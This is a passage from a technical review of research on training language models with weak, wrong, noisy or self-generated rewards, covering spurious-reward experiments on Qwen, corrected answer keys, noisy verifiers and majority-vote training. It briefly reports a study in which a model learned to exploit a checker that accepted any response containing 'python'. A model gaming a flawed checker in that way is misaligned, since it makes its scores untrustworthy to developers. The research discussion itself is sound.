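| Benchmark | Model before training | Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred responses | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
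| AlpacaEval 2 (chat responses, marked by a model) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

Qwen 2.5 3B was twice as good at MATH problems as the model it helped to train, so the gain on MATH is not evidence of learning from weak data. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the rise in the average, and some of that may come from a style that the marking model rates highly. The results on school arithmetic are more convincing. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and an even smaller model from the same family raised that score from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B itself scored only 66.2.

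Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the ratings of preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought little further improvement.

Two of the datasets made the model worse than it was before training, even though they contained the strongest responses. They paired responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with responses from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. Training on these pairs made the model less likely to produce either response, which can happen with DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm here because both responses were better than the model's own, so the training suppressed good behaviour.

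### When two poor teachers can improve a good student

Geng and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a simple yes-or-no classifier. The correct rule, the student and two teachers are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Let s be the cosine of the angle between the student and the correct rule, and let t₁ and t₂ be the same for the better and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels can improve it if

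(t₁ − t₂)(1 − s²) > s × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. The left side is the useful part of the signal, and the right side is the part that would make the student's mistakes worse.

For example, suppose s is 0.9, t₁ is 0.5 and t₂ is 0.3. The student is right about 86% of the time, and the teachers 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.038, so the student can improve if the overlap is below about 0.042. If the errors are unrelated and the space has 10,000 dimensions, the overlap is typically only about 0.006. Two teachers that are much worse than the student can therefore improve it, but the student has to stop training before it starts to copy their errors.

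The overlap could be as large as about 0.56 if the errors pointed the same way. Language models learn from much the same text and may share misconceptions, so the proof's assumption that errors are unrelated is the one least likely to hold for real models. If two models make a mistake equally often, the difference between them can't correct it.

The proof also doesn't cover wrong-over-wrong preferences. When there are only two possible labels, two different answers can't both be wrong, so every pair that teaches the student anything contains a correct label. The Tülu experiment is similar, since Qwen 2.5 3B answers most arithmetic questions correctly. Geng and colleagues show that a developer doesn't have to know which responses are right. Their responses were weak on average, but many were correct.

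The developer has to know which model is better overall. Model size was a good guide within one family, but researchers learned this from earlier tests with answer keys. On a task that no model can do, a larger model might not give better answers than a smaller one.

### Wrong answers as examples of what to avoid

Wrong answers can also teach a model without being ranked, if the developer labels them as wrong. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of the same model on multiple-choice questions, one to produce correct answers and the other to produce wrong ones. To answer a new question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the right-answer copy minus its log-probability under the wrong-answer copy.

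One of their examples asks which substance is a compound. The options include table salt, which is correct, and salt water, which is not. Suppose the right-answer copy gives salt water a probability of 30% and table salt 28%, so on its own it would choose salt water. If the wrong-answer copy gives salt water 40% and table salt 10%, the ratios are 0.75 for salt water and 2.8 for table salt, so the combined system chooses table salt.

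On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral answered 60.0% correctly before training and 66.3% after training on 6,615 correct answers. Adding a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of wrong answers, raised this to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. Correct answers were hardly needed, since replacing the copy trained on them with the original model gave fairly similar results.

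So few wrong answers can't teach a model much science. If a question has four options that seem equally likely, learning that one of them is wrong provides about 0.4 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for learning the correct answer. At that rate, 128 wrong answers provide about 53 bits. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the correct answers in pretraining and that the wrong examples helped it distinguish them from plausible alternatives.

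Another possible explanation is that wrong options have a recognisable style. Test writers invent them to mislead, and may word them differently from correct answers. The wrong-answer copy could learn to recognise this wording and do well without any knowledge of science. This skill would be useless for questions without options. The method also can't easily write its own answers, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple choice.

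The researchers compared three kinds of wrong answer: wrong options from the same question, answers to other science questions, and unrelated text such as "is playing the piano". Wrong options from the same question, which were the most plausible, worked best. Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66.3% from correct answers alone. Such text can't have taught the model which scientific claims are false, so some of the benefit must come from something else. For instance, subtracting the second copy's score may cancel out a general preference for certain kinds of phrase.

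This method needs an answer key, because the developer has to know which options are wrong. It also relies on test writers who can think of convincing mistakes, which takes some expertise. A model might be able to write these mistakes instead. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a dedicated model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers to improve another model. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Tian and colleagues that training directly on wrong reasoning can improve results on subjects outside the training data.

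### Penalties without rewards

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of rewards and penalties in RLVR. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct responses, with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong responses, with a reward of −1. Each copy practised on 7,500 competition problems, generating eight responses to each.

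| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties and one-tenth rewards | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalizing wrong responses without rewarding correct ones raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. It also preserved the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts, while training with rewards alone lowered that share by 5.7 points. The differences on AIME at 256 attempts are less reliable because AIME has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

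Zhu and colleagues explain the result by working out how a penalty changes the probabilities of the next piece of text. A model calculates these probabilities from a score for each candidate. Suppose that y is the candidate it chose in a wrong response, v is any other candidate, and p is the probability of each. The penalty changes their scores in proportion to

score of y: −p(y) × (1 − p(y))

score of v: +p(v) × p(y)

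Suppose a model gives 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 15%, and spreads the rest over other candidates. The correct number is 7, but the model chooses 6. With a step size of 1, the penalty lowers the score of 6 by 0.25 and raises the scores of 7 and 8 by 0.15 and 0.075. The probability of 6 falls to about 41%, and those of 7 and 8 rise to about 37% and 17%.

The penalty provides no information about whether 7 is better than 8. 7 gains more because the model already gave it a higher probability. If the model had given the correct number a probability of 0.1%, the same penalty would have raised it only to about 0.105%, and most of the probability taken from the penalized answer would have gone to other wrong answers. Penalties therefore help most when the correct answer is already among the model's most likely alternatives.

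An experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this interpretation. Zhu and colleagues trained the model with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, switched off. Training with penalties alone raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH problems to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it could already reach with the mode on, while rewards alone brought no improvement. Their main experiments used only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, so a model with less knowledge to draw on might benefit less.

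Penalties may have an advantage over GRPO on very hard questions. When all eight responses are wrong, GRPO has no effect, but a fixed penalty of −1 still moves the model away from them. With enough repetition, the model might eventually try an approach that works, but there are so many possible wrong answers that it could also drift between them for a long time.

Training on penalties alone also deteriorated after hundreds of updates. Adding rewards for correct responses at a tenth of the usual strength prevented this and gave the best overall results.

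Zhu and colleagues still needed an answer key, because they identified wrong responses by comparing them with the correct answer. Without a key, a developer would need another way to tell that a response is wrong, such as checking whether a program crashes or a proof contains an invalid step.

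## Experiments that corrupt the answer key

The first prominent experiment to fill an answer key with wrong answers suggested that correct ones hardly mattered. Other researchers then re-examined its test questions and its supposedly wrong answers.

### Rewards for wrong answers and coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, using GRPO with several rewards. Training lasted 300 steps and used DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

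| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To get the wrong answers, the researchers took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept the questions where that answer didn't match the key. The model was therefore rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make. Youden's index is negative for such labels and zero for coin flips, so the theory predicts that the wrong answers will make the model worse and that the coin flips will not change it on average. Instead, both produced most of the gain that correct answers did.

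On AIME 2024, a harder competition, rewarding wrong answers and rewarding by coin flip each added 10.2 points, or about three problems, compared with 15.3 points for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, and the effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed level or got worse with wrong answers and coin flips. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct answers. If the wrong answers had contained useful information about mathematics, the other families should have benefited too. The gains more likely came from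 something Qwen models had learned before this training began.

### A habit of writing programs

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, often followed by the model's prediction of the output, since it couldn't run code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and responses in ordinary language 35.0%. Training with wrong answers, coin flips or the format reward raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Training with correct answers also raised the share at first, but it gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that correct answers taught the model something beyond writing code more often.

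A prompt could bring out the same habit without training. When the researchers made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code can't be the whole explanation, however. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder tests. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so training on them rewarded reasoning that was mostly sound.

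The starting score was also unusually easy to raise. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a meaningless prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like the team's others, the meaningless prompt raised the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from overcoming a default prompt that suited the model badly.

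### How a coin flip can favour old habits

Coin flips reward and penalise every kind of response equally often, so they need a separate explanation. Shao and colleagues found one in clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. If the limit is 20%, rewards stop affecting a piece of text once its probability has risen by more than 20%, but penalties still affect it. Once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, only rewards affect it.

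A piece of text with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, after which random rewards can only push it back down. Text with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 102%. The lower limit restricts how far either probability can fall. Over many updates, random rewards can therefore shift a model towards what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, though the results varied so much that some runs improved by chance.

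This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists a competing account in which the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are. The studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so it is hard to choose between the two accounts.

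Shao and colleagues became more cautious in their February 2026 revision. They made clipping the main explanation and warned that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and use spurious rewards as a control.

### Whether the model had seen the test

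*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. That is hard to explain unless Qwen's data contained the problems or close copies of them. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

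*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers inside the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model that had adopted a better method would also get such questions right, so this evidence partly assumes its conclusion.

Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories, so it may have memorised types of problem and a way to solve them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. MATH-500 could still have leaked into the model's training data.

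Both explanations trace the improvement to pretraining, but a good habit should help with new problems and a memorised answer should not. The small gains on AIME 2025 favour memorisation, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit from habit.

### Right answers among the wrong ones

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang questioned whether the supposedly wrong answers in the original experiment were in fact wrong. They checked 20 at random and found that eight were correct. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In others the checking software failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

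They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find to each problem, and a program compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. GPT-5 checked those the program still counted as wrong. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand, improved its instructions and repeated the process. They found no mistakes in the last 100, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3%.

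The procedure removed 16.4% of the data, or about 2,500 problems, and left 12,769. If 16.4% is the true share of correct answers, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample was probably unrepresentative, so 16.4% is the better estimate.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set and on a set with correct answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier school competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In the original experiment, the model trained on wrong answers had scored within 5.0 points of the one trained on correct answers on MATH-500. The two teams used different software and settings, so the correct answers hidden in the first dataset may not explain the whole difference between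 their results.

The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. A 1.5-point loss could be chance, but the steady rise is less likely to be. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of error is safe.

During training, the model earned 149% more reward on wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. Its responses became less varied and averaged 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct answers. Its test results peaked around step 200 of 600, after about one pass through the data, which fits the theory that a model can memorise the wrong answers when questions repeat.

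Random answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. The coin-flip result was different, perhaps because a coin flip rewards about half of all responses, whereas a random number rewards only the rare response that happens to match it. If one of 16 responses matches, it receives a GRPO score of +3.87, so a few chance matches could have a large influence on training.

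### Which of the original claims survive

Zhu and Kang refute the claim that wrong answers work almost as well as correct ones. Once they had removed the correct answers, training on the remaining wrong ones worked no better than rewarding the model for format. However, their description of the earlier findings as "invalid" is too broad.

The evidence still supports the weaker claim that training on wrong answers can raise a model's score, though the gain may be small. With one attempt per question, Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong answers did better on average than the base model, an improvement they call slight. With more than one attempt, it scored lower than the base model, by up to 6.1 points. The model trained on correct answers beat every alternative by 4.6 to 16.6 points.

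Sharpening would raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Zhu and Kang's results therefore support the view that Qwen's gains came from pretraining, since a reward with no information about mathematics did at least as well as the wrong answers. Their results don't affect the coin-flip experiment, which used no answers, or the finding that these effects rarely appear outside the Qwen family.

### Mistakes that people made

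Researchers had chosen these wrong answers to match the model's own mistakes. A developer is more likely to face mistakes made by the people who wrote the key. To test the effect of such mistakes, Zhu and Kang used the 600 BIRD database queries that they had checked by hand, 372 (62%) of which they had corrected.

They trained five models on the original queries and, separately, on the corrected ones. The five were two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, so the results don't depend on one model family. They tested the models on a part of BIRD in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498 questions. Training on the original queries made the models 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than training on the corrected ones.

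This is the strongest evidence that errors in a real answer key matter. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from rewarding wrong queries and how much from having fewer correct ones. Training on only the 228 queries that needed no correction would help separate the two effects. The people who corrected the training queries and the test queries may also have resolved ambiguous requests in the same way. If so, some of the advantage may come from the model trained on corrected queries learning which reading the test expects.

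### Why correcting the rewards does not correct the key

Several methods try to undo the effect of a faulty checker during training. Cai and colleagues proposed two. Their backward correction uses the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong responses, a and b, and replaces each verdict, 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − b) / (a − b)

For example, if a checker accepts 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 1.4 for acceptance and −0.6 for rejection. A right response then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect checker would give. The closer the two acceptance rates are, the more the correction magnifies random variation.

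Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right responses. A developer can estimate this rate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected right answers because of their format. With ordinary checkers, the improvement was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

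*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar correction that treats each error as an independent random flip. It improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points with real reward models, but the researchers had to estimate the error rates from questions with known answers. Both teams apply their corrections after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Normalisation removes any shift or scaling applied equally to all rewards, so it would cancel a correction made earlier.

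These methods fail when the key is wrong, because the checker scores wrong responses that match it above right ones. In the example above, the right response would still get −0.6 and the matching wrong response 1.4. The formula makes the same adjustment on every question, so it can't reverse that ranking only where the key is wrong. A developer who knew which keys were wrong could correct or remove them instead.

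Zhu and Kang confirmed this with keys that were 50% wrong. They tested the forward correction, giving it the true error rate, and four general improvements to GRPO. DAPO and SAPO change the clipping limits, Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, and TIS compensates for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers. On the BIRD queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

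### Checkers that err at random

Models tolerate errors much better when the errors don't recur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming tasks and reversed some of the test suites' verdicts. When they reversed all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups, the best result stayed within two points of training without errors. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

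This is probably because many groups contain only right or only wrong responses. Reversing every verdict in such a group changes nothing, but reversing just one creates a false signal. If a checker wrongly rejects one of eight right responses, that response gets a score of −2.65.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The highest average test reward during training was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, which is equivalent to coin flips. Raising both rates from 5% to 30% therefore removed about a fifth of the checker's advantage over coin flips. These figures are rough, since the runs used a single random seed and a peak score doesn't show any later decline. The researchers also warn that their results don't establish whether wrong acceptances are generally worse than wrong rejections.

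In another experiment, Gupta and Joshi used a language model to judge the responses. They report a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. If these scores are comparable with those above, the small judge was worse than coin flips. A judging model tends to repeat the same mistakes, so its error rate alone is a poor guide to how much it harms training.

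Wrong rewards do more harm to other models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30% of questions. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. They had switched off clipping, and scores recovered by about six points when they restored it in a short test.

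More computation doesn't necessarily make up for the errors, although Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that it should. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on two very small Qwen2.5 models by adding errors to the rewards for school arithmetic and sampling more responses per question. The gap in accuracy between training with and without the added errors persisted even with much more computation.

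Errors that a model can learn to trigger do the most damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6% with this checker and 85.6% with a sound one. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Some studies find imperfect checkers good enough, while others find noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these studies disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of errors. Random errors mainly slow learning, while wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes steadily lower its accuracy. This explanation is convincing for the main experiments, but of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen models respond unusually to meaningless rewards,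 so it is uncertain how well the pattern holds for other model families.

### Replacing suspicious answers during training

A developer who can't identify the wrong keys in advance might find them during training. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with 10% to 90% of the answers wrong. Some wrong answers were strings the model would almost never produce, and others were mistakes it made during training.

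With half the answers wrong, the model at first improved about equally on questions with correct and incorrect keys, but later fell behind on those with incorrect keys. According to Yang and colleagues, the early improvement was similar because questions share methods, so learning from a correct key also helps with similar questions whose keys are wrong.

Their method, online label refinement, takes advantage of this early period. It tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer is becoming more frequent and has been the most common one over training so far, the method uses it in place of the key. When half the keys were strings that the model would almost never produce, ordinary GRPO averaged 36.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and the new method averaged 44.9%. Ordinary GRPO scored 44.5% when only 10% of the keys were such strings. Across all error rates, the average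 gain was 3.6 points when the wrong keys were these strings and 3.9 points when they were the model's own mistakes.

The theory behind the method assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer more often than the wrong one in the key. Shao and colleagues' dataset breaks this assumption on every question whose key is truly wrong, because they selected questions on which the model's most common answer was the wrong one. On these questions the method would keep the wrong answer, unless training on other questions first changed the model's most common answer.

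## Experiments that remove the answer key

Yang and colleagues' method still starts from an answer key. A developer without one can treat the model's most common answer to every question as correct. The resulting reward is intrinsic, meaning that it comes only from the model's own outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the main intrinsic rewards and analyzes the effects of training on them.

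### Rewards for agreement and for confidence

One family of intrinsic rewards measures agreement among responses. Its best-known member is majority voting, from Zuo and colleagues' *TTRL* (2025). The model writes several responses to a question, and each response earns

reward = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

If five of eight responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, the five that answer 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Training then continues as in ordinary RLVR. The method needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it can't score essays or advice.

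The other family measures how confident the model was while it wrote. At each position t, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities form the distribution πₜ, the token the model chooses is yₜ, and the response has n tokens.

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over t of D(U‖πₜ) | Distributions far from U, which gives every token the same probability |
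| Token entropy | −(average over t of H(πₜ)) | Distributions that favour a few tokens |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) × sum of log πₜ(yₜ) | Tokens the model considered likely |
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × πₙ(yₙ) | A whole response the model considered likely |

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D measures the distance between two distributions. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51, so both rewards are higher for the 90–10 split. Neither family of rewards checks whether an answer is right, so both depend on the model being right more often when its responses agree or when it is confident.

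### How majority voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues start from a common training objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus β times the distance from the current model. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With majority voting, responses that give the most common answer gain a factor of e^(1/β), and the others gain nothing. If the most common answer has a share p of the model's responses, the most that one update can raise it to is

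p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a share of 0.40 can reach at most 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. These limits are the same for right and wrong answers because the formula doesn't include correctness. A real update moves the share only part of the way to its limit.

Under the theorem, the share of the most common answer approaches 100%. This assumes that the same answer stays most common throughout training and that every update raises its share. He et al. tested both assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses in each vote. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start kept its lead, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 updates.

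The first assumption is less likely to hold in ordinary training. With only eight responses, an answer with a 10% share can easily lose a vote, and training on one question can change which answer is most common on another.

The penalty in the derivation is also measured against the model as it changes. If it were measured against the starting model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. Developers often use a penalty of that kind, but He and colleagues found that adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. The formula suggests this is because e^(1/β) is e^200 when β is that small, which allows the leading answer to take almost the entire share.

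They extend the argument less formally to the confidence rewards, which are also higher for outputs the model already prefers. Self-certainty doesn't fit the argument exactly, because it can be high even when the model chooses an unlikely token, but it still pushes the model towards narrower distributions.

When the most common answer is wrong, majority voting creates the same kind of label that Shao and colleagues created on purpose, so Youden's index is negative on that question. Zuo and colleagues describe a partial safeguard they call a lucky hit. Suppose two of eight responses share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer but still correctly gives 0 to the other five wrong responses, so five of the eight rewards are accurate. But training still favours the shared wrong answer and penalises the only right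 one, so a high share of accurate rewards doesn't guarantee that training moves the model towards the right answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the model's responses agreed with one another increasingly often, but its rewards became less accurate and its test scores fell.

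The researchers tested five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the penalty and the number of responses. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable choices only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

Training with majority voting collapsed sooner when more responses were sampled for each vote. It collapsed within 220 updates with 16 responses and within 180 with 32, but lasted for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote more reliably picks the answer the model gives most often, so every update pushes in the same direction. If noise in the vote were the only problem, larger votes should have delayed the collapse.

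The five rewards also failed in different ways. Sequence probability made responses very short, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If the model gives each token a probability of 90%, a ten-token response earns 0.35 and a 100-token response earns 0.00003. Token entropy and average log-probability don't penalise length this way, but with them the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Self-certainty was the most stable when the settings changed, but it improved the model least.

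### One problem at a time

Average scores can't show whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes or from repeating right answers more often. He and colleagues therefore trained 25 copies of the model, each on a single problem from MATH-500, using average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether each copy's answer was right when it always chose its most likely next token.

This answer changed from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer it already preferred. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even though the answer the model preferred step by step was wrong, so the reward led the model to a better answer that it could already write.

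Training on one problem can still help with another. In a second test, the researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the most confident response was usually wrong. It became more confident in those mistakes, but its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The same weights produce every answer, so training that makes the model rely more on its preferences for one problem also does so for others, which raises accuracy where the preferred answer is right.

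This is weak evidence of a general benefit. The model had already improved on both test problems when it trained on them directly, so the researchers knew that greater confidence would help there. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the early gain to learning the expected output format. That skill would carry over from any problem, including one the model gets wrong.

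### Why small sets of questions are safer

He et al. next trained with majority voting on 32 to 16,384 problems, using 600 updates in every run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They compared 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and found the same difference.

They suggest that the model learns separate facts about a few questions without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that after 600 updates, the trained model's responses had moved about twice as far from the original's with 512 problems as with 32.

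GRPO may also contribute, since a question stops affecting the model once all the responses to it agree. With 32 problems, the model soon reached almost complete agreement, so the problems had little further effect on it. With a large set, the model keeps getting questions on which its responses still differ.

This makes majority voting more suitable for test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the questions it has to answer, without their answers. Training on 40 AMC problems improved results on those problems and on AIME 2024, without the collapse that occurred when training on the full set of 17,000.

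Training on a small set can be safe even when the votes are wrong. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its responses. Almost every label was wrong throughout training, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. The improvement can't have come from the answers in those labels and, as in the experiments with deliberately wrong keys, probably came from something the Qwen model had already learned.

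### Whether a model can beat its own vote

Under the theorem, training with majority voting should raise single-attempt accuracy to that of the original model's vote and no further. He and colleagues also report exceeding this limit when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 100 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A vote among 1,024 of the original model's responses was right on 50.8% of the problems, while the trained model was right 68.1% of the time on a single attempt. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for its original vote.

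At least some of the leading answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which violates the first assumption. The researchers conclude that majority voting can make a model more capable. This seems to conflict with their view that intrinsic rewards only strengthen existing preferences, but both can be true if training on one question changes the model's leading answer to another question.

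The size of the gain is hard to interpret. The larger model gained about five problems, and in Shao and colleagues' experiment, training that model with coin-flip rewards also raised its score on the same test. A better test would use new problems and a model that doesn't improve with coin-flip rewards.

### What the time to collapse predicts

The collapse may help in choosing which model to train. He and colleagues define the model collapse step as the update at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that correct answers would give. By then, nearly all responses to each question agree, and nearly all are wrong.

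Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RLVR with correct answers. The collapse step predicted that gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring the collapse step for all seven models took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the ordinary training.

The correlation is based on only seven models, which fall into two groups. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 updates and four after 112 to 195. Much of the correlation may come from whatever separates the two groups, in which case the measure would be less useful for choosing between two similar models. The researchers also say that the measure doesn't need correct answers. Their training doesn't use an answer key, but calculating the collapse step does, because its definition compares each reward with the correct one.

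### Training a verifier on the same votes

If a model could recognise its own shared mistakes, it could discard them before they became labels. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions and to check them.

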